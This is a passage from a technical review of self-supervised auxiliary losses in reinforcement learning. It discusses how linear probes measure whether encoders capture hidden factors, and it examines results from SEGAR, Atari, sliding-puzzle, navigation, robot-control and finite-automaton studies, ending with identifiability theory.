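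The score also covers all factors at once, which can hide whether the encoder captures the ones that matter. Suppose an encoder records only which of 16 equally common regions the ball is in. Wrongly matched factor values will have the same region one time in 16, so accuracy can be at most 1 − 1/32, or 96.9%. If the encoder also records whether the ball is light or heavy, this limit rises only to 98.4%. The gain of 1.5 points could easily be smaller than the noise, even if the agent needs to know the mass to get the ball to the goal.

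More total information need not improve generalisation anyway. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper bound on the generalisation gap:

gap ≤ √[ (2D² / |L|) · I(Z; L) ].

Here |L| is the number of training levels, I(Z; L) is the information the actor's representation carries about which level the agent is in, and D is the width of the range of possible values. If there are 100 levels and the representation always determines the level, I(Z; L) is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and the bound is 0.30D. If the representation carries no information about the level, the bound is zero.

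In SEGAR, the ball's mass and the goal's position can together identify a training task. An encoder that records every factor precisely gets a high information score, but it also lets the policy memorise a separate solution for each task. The bound implies that such an agent might generalise badly, not that it will. Garcin and colleagues found in their experiments that the actor benefited from methods that favour what levels have in common over what distinguishes them, and that this mattered more than the kind of information a method was designed to capture.

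The number of training tasks further complicates the comparison, since each point in SEGAR's plots is an agent trained on a different number of tasks. More tasks usually shrink the generalisation gap because they are harder to memorise, and they also change the variety of images the encoder learns from. Information and generalisation could therefore be correlated because both depend on the number of tasks, and this dependence could also hide a real link between them.

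CURL and SPR may also have been at a disadvantage, because Hjelm and colleagues suggest that their original augmentations may not suit SEGAR's images. This is a serious concern because SEGAR displays factor values as colours and textures. SPR's augmentation changes colour and brightness, so the loss could train the encoder to ignore the differences that show an object's mass.

Standard statistics give an idea of how many agents such a study needs. Fisher's transformation turns a correlation r into

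z(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

whose estimate from n independent points has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3). For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% significance level, one needs

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / z(r)]² + 3.

A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a z of 0.31, so an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 85 agents. With 15 agents, the correlation would have to be about 0.67 for the same chance of detection. If half of the variance in the information score is measurement noise, a true correlation of 0.3 shows up as 0.21, and the number of agents needed rises to about 170. Testing for a correlation of 0.3 in agents trained with SPR against zero in agents trained without it takes nearly 170 agents of each kind, even with noiseless scores. Repeated measurements of one agent do not count as separate data points.

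A more direct design would fix the number of training tasks and compare the average information scores of agents trained with and without the loss. This would need far fewer agents. If the loss raised the score by one standard deviation, about 17 agents of each kind would be enough. The comparison would test whether the loss helps the encoder capture the factors, but not whether the agent benefits.

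### Encoders trained without rewards

Earlier studies that probed for individual factors had found clear differences between losses. In the study that introduced ST-DIM, Anand and colleagues used the commented code of 22 Atari games to find which of each game's 128 bytes of memory store variables such as the player's position, the ball's position and the score. This gave them the true values for every frame.

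For each game, they trained encoders on frames from an agent that acted at random. They then trained a linear probe for each variable on 35,000 frames. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect probe. The VAE, or variational autoencoder, learns by reconstructing images, and "pixel prediction" means predicting the next image. The last column gives the score for an encoder trained on the true values, which serves as a practical ceiling.

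| Variable | Untrained | VAE | Pixel prediction | CPC | ST-DIM | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
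| Average over games | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

An untrained network with random weights scored 0.44 on average, better than the VAE, so a probe score is hard to interpret without this baseline. Both contrastive methods clearly beat the untrained network, and ST-DIM did best in every category. Its advantage depended on contrasting separate image patches. A version that contrasted only whole frames averaged 0.55 overall and 0.37 on small objects.

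Results on the game Boxing show why the patches matter. The screen includes a clock, and an encoder can match a frame with the next one using the clock alone. The CPC encoder scored 0.79 on the clock but only 0.04 to 0.19 on the boxers' coordinates. ST-DIM scored 0.92 on the clock and 0.37 to 0.56 on the coordinates. Pixel prediction, unlike CPC, did better on the boxers (0.42 to 0.54) than on the clock (0.27), which covers far fewer pixels.

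In *Supervise Thyself*, Racah and Pal (2019) ran a smaller study on two games, also with encoders trained on 10,000 frames from a random agent. In Flappy Bird, the player keeps a bird in the air while pipes move towards it. In Sonic the Hedgehog, the camera follows a character who runs and jumps. Besides a VAE and inverse dynamics, they tested two losses that use time. One trains the encoder to tell whether three frames are in the right order, and the other trains it to predict how far apart two frames are. The table gives the percentage of frames in which a linear probe picked the correct position bin out of 16.

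| Encoder | Bird | Pipe | Bird, new colours | Pipe, new colours | Sonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.6 | 52.1 | 34.0 | 7.4 | 23.9 |
| VAE | 36.2 | 76.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 53.8 |
| Inverse dynamics | 91.7 | 81.6 | 36.5 | 8.9 | 25.8 |
| Frame order | 75.4 | 87.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 11.2 |
| Time between frames | 56.1 | 92.4 | 46.9 | 16.2 | 10.4 |

In Flappy Bird, each loss worked best for the object most useful for its task. The bird responds to the player's actions, so inverse dynamics captured it best. The pipes move steadily across the screen, which makes them a good measure of elapsed time. In Sonic, the two losses based on time did worse than an untrained network. Racah and Pal suggest that the moving background contained nothing that moved as consistently as the pipes. They add that Sonic's response to an action is unpredictable, since pressing "right" has no effect in mid-air, which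 may be why inverse dynamics barely improved on the untrained network.

When the colours in Flappy Bird were changed, the probe's accuracy in locating the bird from the inverse-dynamics encoder fell from 91.7% to 36.5%, about the level of the untrained network. These tests reused the original probes, so the encoder may still have encoded the bird's position in a form that the old probe could not decode. Retraining the probe on the new colours would have settled this.

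Both studies trained their encoders without a reward. They show that a contrastive or predictive loss can capture factors that cannot easily be decoded from an untrained network, and that which factors it captures depends on the loss. But an auxiliary loss is used alongside reward, so it has to add something to what the agent already learns from reward.

Anand and colleagues also probed PPO agents that had learned from reward for 50 million steps. Their average F1 score was 0.27, against 0.38 for an untrained network on the same frames, and they beat the untrained network in only one of the 22 games. These scores suggest that an auxiliary loss could improve the representation a lot, but an agent can play perfectly with a very low probe score. The PPO agent for Pong won its games 21 to 0 with a score of 0.09. The probe tested whether exact positions could be decoded, whereas a Pong player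 mainly needs to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle. An encoder can record this difference without making either position easy to decode. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

### Sliding puzzles

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, compared probe scores with learning speed in agents that had both an auxiliary loss and a reward. Each puzzle is a picture cut into a three-by-three grid, with eight tiles and one empty space. The agent slides tiles until the picture is whole, and its reward depends on how far the tiles are from their proper places. Before each training run, the experimenters draw a pool of pictures, and each episode uses one. A larger pool makes the images more varied but leaves the rules unchanged.

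They trained several versions of SAC and PPO, five times each, and measured how many steps an agent took to reach a success rate of 80%. Training stopped when the agent solved 100 puzzles in a row or after 10 million steps, whichever came first. They then trained a linear probe to predict the arrangement of the tiles. Across agents and pool sizes, probe accuracy and the number of steps had a correlation of −0.81 (p = 1.1 × 10⁻¹³), so agents whose probes were more accurate tended to learn faster.

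The table gives their results for SAC. The DBC loss makes the distance between two representations match how much the situations they represent differ in reward and in what happens next. The method in the last row predicts both the next representation and the reward.

| Agent | Steps, 5 pictures (millions) | Probe accuracy, 5 pictures | Steps, 10 pictures (millions) | Probe accuracy, 10 pictures |
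|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 0.91 | 97.6% | 1.65 | 93.3% |
| With augmentation (RAD) | 0.42 | 98.7% | 0.82 | 89.7% |
| With CURL | 1.56 | 97.1% | 5.24 | 89.5% |
| With SPR | 3.68 | 94.3% | 10 (limit) | 75.5% |
| With DBC | 0.99 | 94.3% | 10 (limit) | 76.6% |
| With reconstruction | 1.04 | 95.5% | 2.03 | 88.7% |
| With a VAE | 5.30 | 78.2% | 10 (limit) | 64.8% |
| With next-step and reward prediction | 2.08 | 96.7% | 10 (limit) | 81.9% |

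These numbers come from the paper's appendix. The main table lists 2.13 million steps for DBC with ten pictures, but the appendix value fits better with that agent's final success rate of 2%.

The correlation supports the idea that agents that represent the factors well also learn quickly, but the individual results for CURL and SPR were poor. With ten pictures, both losses made the tile arrangement harder to decode than with SAC alone, and both slowed learning. SPR's final success rate was 9%.

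CURL may have done poorly because its encoder can reach a low loss by recording the positions of only a few tiles. In a batch of 4,096 observations from ten pictures, about 410 show each picture. Four tiles can be placed in 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 ways, which is enough to distinguish most of those 410 observations. Recording the other four tiles then lowers the loss very little, although the agent needs their positions to solve the puzzle. De Oliveira and colleagues similarly suggest that CURL favours features of the whole image over details of the tiles. For SPR, they suggest that the difficulty is that the image changes abruptly at every move and the same move looks different in each picture.

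The experiments used standard settings for most methods and did not tune the auxiliary losses in depth, so better-tuned versions might do better. The results show that these losses can make factors harder to decode on this task, but not that they always will.

All the agents had success rates close to zero on new pictures, even after training on as many as 100 pictures. SAC trained on a single picture had a probe accuracy of 100% but solved none of the puzzles made from new pictures. With a familiar picture, an agent can memorise what each tile looks like and where it goes, but with a new one it has to work out where each tile belongs from how the parts fit together. A probe may therefore have perfect accuracy on a factor even when the encoder can recover that factor only from images like those in training.

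### Why the puzzles show a link and SEGAR does not

De Oliveira and colleagues compared probe accuracy with learning speed on the training pictures, whereas Hjelm and colleagues focused mostly on the generalisation gap. Hardly any of the puzzle agents succeeded on new pictures, so their results provide no evidence of a link between probe accuracy and success there.

The puzzle study also had a more suitable probe. Every tile's position matters for solving the puzzle, so a probe for the arrangement measures only relevant information, whereas SEGAR's score mixes relevant and irrelevant factors. The puzzle agents also varied much more, from near-perfect solvers to agents that learned almost nothing, which makes a correlation easier to detect.

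Some of that range comes from the number of pictures, since larger pools lowered probe accuracy and slowed learning for nearly every method. But this does not explain the whole correlation, because the table's figures for the eight SAC agents with ten pictures still have a correlation of −0.83. Most of that correlation reflects the difference between agents that learned the task and agents that did not. Among the four that reached 80% success, the correlation is −0.26, and four points are too few to distinguish this from zero.

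The agent with augmentation is a clear exception to the pattern. With ten pictures, it learned twice as fast as SAC alone, although its probe accuracy was 3.6 points lower. Its faster learning therefore cannot be explained by the tile arrangement being more linearly decodable at the end of training.

### What a correlation across methods leaves open

Even a strong correlation does not establish that better representations cause faster learning, because success may also improve the representation. An agent that solves puzzles sees many nearly finished arrangements, and its critic learns to distinguish good positions from bad ones. In SAC, the critic's gradient trains the encoder, so what the critic learns can make the tiles easier to decode. The probes were run after training, when the successful agents had already had this benefit.

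Slow learning and low probe accuracy could also share a cause, even if probe accuracy has no effect on learning. For example, an auxiliary loss with too much weight could produce both by pulling the encoder away from features useful to the critic.

Changing decodability directly gives better evidence about cause. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) tests robot systems that plan by predicting future representations, and in one version adds a loss that trains the network to make the true position of the robot's hand linearly decodable. On a stacking task, this loss reduced the error in reading the hand's position from 1.18 to 0.58 centimetres, but the success rate fell from 29.5% to 24.4% over 1,000 trials (p = 0.0009). On a pushing task, a similar loss raised success by 1.45 percentage points, just short of statistical significance.

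The result may not carry over to an ordinary policy, because these systems choose actions by planning and the loss uses true positions, which are not available to CURL and SPR. But it shows that making a relevant factor easier to decode can make an agent worse, so the puzzle correlation may not be causal.

### Agents that differ only in the loss

Liu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing two versions of their control agent, one without self-prediction and one without next-image prediction. They used linear probes to predict the robot's true physical state from each agent's representations. Probes on the agent that kept self-prediction generally estimated the current state better, while probes on the agent that kept image prediction generally estimated the next state better. The next-state probes used a joint representation of the current state and action.

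The robot's current state could be decoded about as well from the complete agent as from the self-prediction version. So adding self-prediction to an agent that already predicted images tended to make the current state easier to decode. It also slightly raised the average score in the ablation, as the usual explanation predicts. But the next state was often harder to decode from the complete agent than from the version without self-prediction. Every version in the probing comparison had at least one of the two predictive losses, so the comparison doesn't show how either loss compares with having neither.

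Miller, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, trained a simulated robot hand with PPO alone and with several auxiliary losses, including a self-prediction loss much like SPR's. The hand has no camera and relies on its joint sensors and 17 touch sensors. The researchers then estimated the mutual information between the representation and the true state of the balls the hand was handling.

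In one task, the hand rotates two balls around each other in its palm. The agent with self-prediction had almost three times as much information about the balls as plain PPO, and it was the only one in which the estimator detected information about individual ball positions. It also performed better. In a ball-bouncing task, however, plain PPO had the most information but made fewer bounces, averaging 69 in ten seconds against 79 for self-prediction. Miller and colleagues attribute the high information in PPO to a repetitive motion that trapped the ball. When the ball always moves with the hand in the same way, the joint sensor readings nearly determine its position, so PPO's encoder may simply have had more informative observations.

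Their method of estimation can miss information that an agent has recorded. In the bouncing task, the agents trained to reconstruct sensor readings were estimated to have no information about the full state of the ball. Yet separate estimates showed that the same agents had recorded how long the ball had been out of contact, which is part of that state. A representation cannot carry less information about the whole state than about one part of it, so the estimate of zero was evidently too low. The estimator worked from 5,000 samples and a version of the representation compressed from 256 numbers to 13.

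How much a loss can add also depends on what the agent learns without it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* tests this with an auxiliary loss that predicts the true hidden state, which helps the encoder more directly than CURL or SPR could. On simple tasks, this loss added almost nothing to PPO, because PPO already recovered the state from reward. It helped more on complex tasks and with A2C, a weaker algorithm. There was also little room for improvement on the puzzles with five pictures, where SAC alone already had a probe accuracy of 97.6%. Self-prediction had much more room to help in the two-ball task, where plain PPO often failed.

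## Experiments with factors that no single image shows

An encoder can read a ball's position from a single frame, but it has to infer the ball's mass, or the position of an object that is out of view, from a sequence of observations and actions. A predictive loss should help most with hidden factors like these, because predicting where a ball will go often requires information about how it responds to a push.

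### What a push reveals

Suppose a ball lies at rest on a smooth floor, and the agent pushes it with a force of 2 for one time step. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so a ball of mass 1 reaches speed 2 and a ball of mass 2 reaches speed 1. In two frames taken one step apart after the push, the lighter ball moves 2 units and the heavier ball moves 1, so the frames and the force together reveal the mass. As with inverse dynamics, the frames alone are not enough, since a force of 4 would also give the heavier ball a speed of 2.

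A predictive loss doesn't always train the encoder to infer the ball's mass. If the ball isn't pushed again, it keeps its speed, and a model can predict every later position from the present position and speed alone. After a second push of 2, later positions depend on the mass, because the push adds 2 to the light ball's speed but only 1 to the heavy ball's. If both masses are equally common, the best prediction without information about the mass is an increase of 1.5, which puts the predicted position off by 0.5k after k steps. The squared error is 0.25 after one step and 25 after ten.

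More generally, let F be the hidden factor, Y the target of the prediction, and X everything else the model already knows, such as the ball's speed and the coming pushes. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target, knowing F lowers the best possible average loss by

H(Y|X) − H(Y|X, F) = I(F; Y|X).

When this quantity is zero, the loss gives the encoder no reason to record F, even if the reward depends on it.

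### Belief states and looking further ahead

The first detailed experiments concerned navigation, where an agent may not know exactly where it is. A belief state is the probability distribution over possible states given everything the agent has observed and done. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, tested whether a recurrent network learns a belief state from prediction alone. They recorded an agent moving at random through first-person 3D environments and trained the network with next-image prediction, CPC, or a version of CPC that also receives the agent's future actions. A separate probe then estimated the agent's position and heading from the network's state and the known starting point.

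The table gives the probe's loss, averaged over two runs. Lower is better.

| Training loss | Steps ahead | Maze | Hilly terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next image | 1 | 0.18 | 1.83 |
| CPC | 1 | 0.62 | 3.39 |
| CPC | up to 30 | 0.24 | 2.28 |
| CPC with actions | 1 | 0.64 | 3.35 |
| CPC with actions | up to 30 | 0.18 | 1.59 |

Both contrastive losses did badly with targets only one step ahead, probably because a network can pick out the next frame by its resemblance to the current one. Predicting the next image requires more detail, and in the maze it worked as well as the best contrastive loss.

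The network also encoded how uncertain the agent's position was. In a small gridworld where the agent saw only a 5-by-5 window, the decoded position was spread over many squares until a wall came into view at step 32. It then narrowed to three neighbouring squares, and about 20 steps later to one.

The probe could recover almost nothing, however, about objects whose positions varied between episodes. Guo and colleagues suspected that the objects had too little effect on later images, so they built two versions of a small room with two randomly placed objects. In the first, the objects did nothing. In the second, touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point. With action-conditioned CPC, the probe's loss on object positions was 0.164 in the first version and 0.086 in the second. The network retained information about the objects after the agent turned away in the second version,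 but lost it immediately in the first.

This comparison has a weakness because being sent back also signals to the agent that it has just touched an object, so the second version provides more information as well as a stronger incentive to remember. Even so, the network retained the objects in only one room, although the agent could see them equally well in both.

Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, explain why predicting further ahead should help. In principle, predicting one step is enough, because any longer prediction is a chain of single steps:

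p(oₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₂ | bₜ) = p(oₜ₊₁ | bₜ) · p(oₜ₊₂ | bₜ₊₁),

where bₜ is the network's state and bₜ₊₁ is its update after seeing oₜ₊₁. In practice, the last few frames nearly determine the next one, so the gradient towards remembering anything older is close to zero. A view from further ahead may include a building that the agent passed long ago.

The experiments used randomly generated cities of coloured boxes, with a hand-written policy moving the agent around. Probes estimated the agent's position and an overhead map from the network's state. For every loss tested, predicting further ahead improved both estimates, up to a point. The contrastive loss gave the most accurate positions but poor maps. The best maps came from a generative loss, which learns a probability distribution over later images.

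Gregor and colleagues suggest that the contrastive network could distinguish moments within an episode by location, and different episodes by superficial differences between cities. Neither distinction requires a map. They also tried a memory that stores every past vector, but the probe recovered worse maps from it than from a compressed memory. The stored vectors very likely contained the information, but in a form the probe couldn't use.

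Adding the generative loss to reward-based training made agents learn considerably faster on navigation and building tasks. But maps were harder to decode from these agents than from the networks trained without reward, and the quality of the decoded maps varied a lot during training. Longer predictions did not increase reward, possibly because permanent landmarks on the horizon let the agents find the goal without a map.

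Predicting further ahead raised scores in Ye, Batra and colleagues (2020), *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation*. Their agent had to reach given coordinates in scanned houses it had never seen. It had a position sensor and a compass, so the hidden factor was the layout of the house. The score counts successes and gives more credit for shorter routes. After 40 million frames, it was 0.55 without an auxiliary loss, 0.63 with action-conditioned CPC one step ahead, and 0.66 with predictions up to 4, 8 or 16 steps ahead. Ye and colleagues did not probe for the layout, so the gain may have come from something other than learning it better.

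The target can also be something in the past. Ahmed, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021), in *A Self-Supervised Auxiliary Loss for Deep RL in Partially Observable Settings*, trained an agent's memory to tell which of two earlier observations came first. The agent had to search a 6-by-6 grid for an invisible goal, so it helped to remember where it had been. The average score over ten runs rose from 24.8 to 27.2. Here too, the researchers did not probe the memory to see what it contained.

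### Inferring mass and friction from recent movements

Mass and friction differ from a location in that they usually stay fixed for a whole episode. A context encoder is a network that summarises recent movements in a vector describing such conditions, which the policy then receives along with the current state. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one by prediction. Their method, CaDM, turns the last K changes of state and actions into a context vector zₜ, then minimises

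L = −(1/M) Σᵢ [ln f(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, zₜ) + β · ln b(sᵢ | sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ, zₜ)],

where the sum runs over the next M steps, f predicts the next state, b works backwards to the previous one, and β is a weight. Both models receive a true state and the action at every step. For the ball, they would know the position, speed and push, and lack only the mass. The design therefore leaves the context vector little to contribute except the physics.

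Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots under varying physical conditions, such as body mass, and tested them on values outside the training range. The robots received joint positions and velocities as numbers, not images. The table gives average scores over five runs for the milder of two tests.

| Robot | PPO | PPO with recent history | Context trained on reward | Context trained with CaDM |
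|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 808 | 361 | 642 | 1,224 |
| Half-cheetah with a disabled joint | 1,224 | 967 | 1,162 | 1,454 |
| Ant | 149 | 53 | 207 | 229 |
| Slim humanoid | 3,761 | 2,443 | 3,929 | 4,976 |

The most informative comparison is with the agents in the second column, which received recent states and actions directly. They also had evidence about the physics, but they did worse than plain PPO on all four robots, so CaDM's advantage seems to come from extracting the relevant information. The runs varied widely, with standard deviations of about 550 to 630 for plain PPO and CaDM on the half-cheetah, so the consistency across robots is stronger evidence than the difference on any one robot.

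The gain was much larger for an agent that plans with its learned model. On the half-cheetah, CaDM raised this agent's score on unfamiliar masses from 2,020 to 7,087. The agent kept 86% of its training score in the test with CaDM, compared with 46% without it. This agent uses its predictions to choose actions, so prediction is not only an auxiliary loss here. Lee and colleagues also found that predicting several steps forward and backward worked better than predicting one step forward. In a plot of context vectors from a pole-balancing task, environments with different physics formed separate groups, but Lee and colleagues did not measure how accurately a probe could recover the physical parameters.

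Contrastive context encoders learn to give similar vectors to episodes with the same physics. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Dunion and colleagues, 2024) argues that this draws unnecessary distinctions. A robot arm must push a cube that is too heavy to lift, and must lift one that sticks to a rough table, but it may not need to know the exact mass or friction. The paper's loss, SaNCE, treats the highest-scoring attempts at a task as matching examples and the lowest-scoring ones as negatives. The table gives success rates at moving the cube, averaged over five runs.

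| Loss on the context encoder | Training range | Moderately new mass and friction | Extreme mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Reward and InfoNCE | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Reward and SaNCE | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Reward, InfoNCE and SaNCE | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

Both contrastive losses raised success on new values but raised it more on training values, so the generalisation gap in the moderate test grew from 0.19 with reward alone to 0.31 with InfoNCE and 0.36 with either version of SaNCE. The losses evidently helped the arm cope with varied physics, but its skill did not transfer any more completely to new physics.

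Trained with both losses, the agent pushed cubes of 10 and 30 kilograms and lifted lighter ones, and its context vectors grouped by skill. With InfoNCE alone, the vectors showed no clear grouping. The encoder seems to have learned only which skill suited a cube's mass, not the exact mass. Yu and colleagues also tested a hopping robot, for which a single way of moving suited every mass. Agents there scored about 1,450 in the extreme test with or without a contrastive loss.

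### Hidden automata with a known best score

In robot experiments, nobody knows the best possible score, so it is hard to tell whether an agent failed to infer the hidden factor or failed to act on it. James Allchin's *When Does Reward Teach State?* separates these failures using finite automata, which move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. In the task mod_5, the symbols are the digits of a binary number, and the hidden state is the number's remainder on division by 5. Appending a digit *a* changes the remainder *q* to (2*q* + *a*) mod 5. At each step, the agent chooses the digit with probability one half; otherwise, the environment picks it at random. The agent sees every digit but never the remainder, and it receives a reward of 1 only if the final number is divisible by 5.

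Because the rules are known, one can compute the best chance of success V from state q with r steps left:

V(q, r) = c · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1),

where δ gives the next state and c is the probability that the agent chooses the symbol. With no steps left, V is 1 in a winning state and 0 elsewhere. Take parity, where the agent wins if the number of 1s is even. With one step left, an agent that knows the state wins for certain if it controls the step and half the time if it doesn't, so V is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5, or 0.75. Random play wins half the time, which is 0.67 of the optimum. Allchin reports all rewards as such fractions.

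The probe gap is a linear probe's accuracy at predicting the state minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. The same kind of recurrent network tracked the states perfectly when Allchin trained it on the true answers, so any failure to track them after reinforcement learning is a failure to learn rather than a limit of the network.

The earlier example of an agent predicting an extra symbol that sometimes reveals the hidden state comes from mod_5. The table shows its probe gaps and rewards. Values are averages over three runs in the first row and five in the others. Training episodes had at most 32 steps, and the longer episodes in the last column had 65 to 128.

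| Extra symbol | Prediction loss | Reward | Probe gap | Reward on longer episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always random | Yes | 0.50 | 0.14 | – |
| Informative 10% of the time | No | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Informative 10% of the time | Yes | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

When the symbol was always random, predicting it did not help. An agent with neither the symbol nor the loss also had a reward of 0.50 and a similar probe gap of 0.17. When the symbol was informative, the loss barely changed the reward on episode lengths seen in training. Its clearest benefit was on longer episodes, where the agent has to keep track of the state for longer, though the runs with the loss also varied more there.

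The incentive behind this effect was tiny. The symbol for the true state appears 28% of the time and each of the other four appears 18% of the time. Knowing the state lowers the best possible loss from 1.609 to 1.591 nats, so I(F; Y|X) is about 0.018 nats. A weak dependence between the target and the hidden state was apparently enough, provided it was present at every step.

Agents trained on reward alone often learned much less. Allchin generated 153 further automata and trained PPO agents on each without an auxiliary loss. Of these, 103 were permutation automata, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state. Later symbols therefore cannot erase an earlier symbol's effect on the state, so the agent has to keep a running count. The agents failed the state probe on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the other 50. Failure means that the probe achieved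 less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. Using a nonlinear probe hardly changed the result.

Allchin offers a possible reason. In parity, a single random symbol makes odd and even equally likely, so the final reward no longer depends on what the agent did earlier. If later actions do not respond to earlier symbols, the learning signal for an action s steps before the end shrinks at least as fast as

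(c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ,

up to a constant, where σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. For parity σ is 0, so with c at one half, the signal ten steps back is about a thousandth of its size at the end. Predicting an informative symbol avoids this delay, because its target depends on the present state. Whether that would rescue most of the 86 failures is unknown, as Allchin did not add the loss across that set.

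Allchin also tested whether policies used the state that the probe found. The interventional probe changes a policy's internal features along the direction that encodes the state, to test whether the policy switches to the action that suits the new state. Seven policies had learned the state with an auxiliary loss. They switched in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random changes of the same size. With PPO alone, on a task where the sequence had to end in 101, the state was decodable, but the switching rate ranged from 4% to 47% over five runs, and in two of them it was no higher than with random changes.

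### Targets from the final result or the simulator

Other losses have targets that an agent could not compute from its observations and actions alone. In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) trained MuZero, the planning agent from the Procgen experiments, to also predict who will win a game of Skyjo and how the players will rank. Skyjo players try to finish with a low total on cards that start face down. Haile also gave the network's output layers information about whose point of view to take. The resulting agent won 753 of 1,000 games against ordinary MuZero.

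Linear probes recovered a little information about the hidden cards from the new agent. R² was 0.08 for the total of a player's own face-down cards and 0.17 for the opponent's. For ordinary MuZero, R² was negative, meaning that the probe did worse than guessing the average. But R² was also negative for the new agent before the network added the point of view. Haile did not train a version with only one of the two changes, so we cannot attribute the result to the auxiliary losses.

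Even the positive values may not reflect knowledge of the hidden cards. The average card in the deck is worth about 5 points, so more face-down cards usually mean a higher total. The number of face-down cards is visible, and the probe recovered it with an R² of 0.85. A fairer test would measure whether the representation predicts the total better than this number does.

Nasir, James and colleagues (September 2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict a short text giving their position, goal, current subgoal and inventory, and whether their last action helped. The judgement of whether the action helped comes from the agent's own value estimates, and the simulator or the task's rules supply most of the rest. The agent saw only a 5-by-5 part of a 9-by-9 grid and had to discover the goal and rules for itself.

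Across 60 tasks, the loss made no difference on the easiest and the hardest. It helped on all 15 tasks in which the agent had to create an object and then reach or hold it, and on 40% of those that required placing the new object beside another. Probes also recovered the current subgoal and whether the target was in view more easily from agents trained with the loss than from plain PPO. The agents' greater success may partly explain this, because an agent that never completes the first subgoal provides few examples of later ones for the probe.

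On one task that Nasir and colleagues examined closely, predicting only position and progress worked well, while predicting only the goal and subgoal left the average return at about 0.1. This is surprising because the goal is the factor hidden from the agent. But if each agent trains on a single task, as the separate learning curves suggest, the goal text never changes. The output layer can then memorize it, and encoding more information wouldn't improve the prediction.

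These differences matter for judging losses such as CURL and SPR, which have no access to answers from a simulator.

| Source of the target | Losses |
|---|---|
| The agent's own observations and actions | Next-image prediction, CPC, order of observations, CaDM, Allchin's extra symbol |
| Knowledge of which episodes share the same physics | InfoNCE on the context encoder |
| Rewards or the final result | SaNCE, SkyNet |
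| The simulator's hidden state or rules | Most of the text in Nasir and colleagues |

Only the losses in the first row are fully self-supervised. The evidence that they help an encoder recover hidden factors comes mainly from Guo, Gregor, Lee and Allchin. In all four, the target depended on the hidden factor even given the information the network already had. A target without that dependence, such as a random symbol, does not train the encoder to infer the factor. But the dependence is not enough on its own. The layout of Gregor's cities determined what the agent would see next, yet the contrastive network could identify the right image from its location and learned only a poor map.

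## Proofs about when the losses recover latent variables

A proof can establish what every encoder that minimizes a loss must learn, while experiments show only what particular encoders learned in particular environments. However, a proof applies only to environments that meet its assumptions. The most relevant recent theorem concerns a loss closely related to self-prediction. It guarantees that a linear probe can recover every factor exactly, but it assumes an environment much simpler than those where reinforcement-learning agents usually train.

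### Why recovery needs assumptions

Let z be the list of true factors, g the process that turns them into an observation, and f the encoder. The representation is h(z) = f(g(z)). Ideally, h would return the factors, but many encoders can fit the same observations equally well.

Suppose the two coordinates of a ball's position are independent and have the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, centred on the middle of the arena. Rotating each position about the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre winds the arena into a spiral. Rotation doesn't change a point's distance from the centre, and the distribution is the same in every direction, so the spiral coordinates have exactly the same distribution as the true ones. An encoder that outputs the spiral coordinates keeps all the information about the ball's position, yet a linear probe would recover almost none of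 it. A collection of separate images is therefore not enough to distinguish the true coordinates from the spiral ones.

Researchers call this the problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data and the training objective together determine the latent variables and, if so, how precisely. The order of the frames can help to solve it. When the ball moves slightly outwards, its true coordinates change slightly, but its spiral coordinates can change a lot because the point also turns. A loss that rewards similar representations for successive frames therefore favours the true coordinates.

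Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) explain in *DSReg* that early proofs for contrastive losses also relied on structure of this kind. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) assumed that the statistics of the factors change from one segment of a recording to the next. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) proved that contrastive learning can invert the process that generates observations. Their proof requires the similarity score in the loss to match how one observation's factors are distributed around those of its paired observation. Separating individual factors also requires this distribution to be non-Gaussian. An experimenter who doesn't know the factors cannot easily check either condition.

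### A world of Gaussian factors

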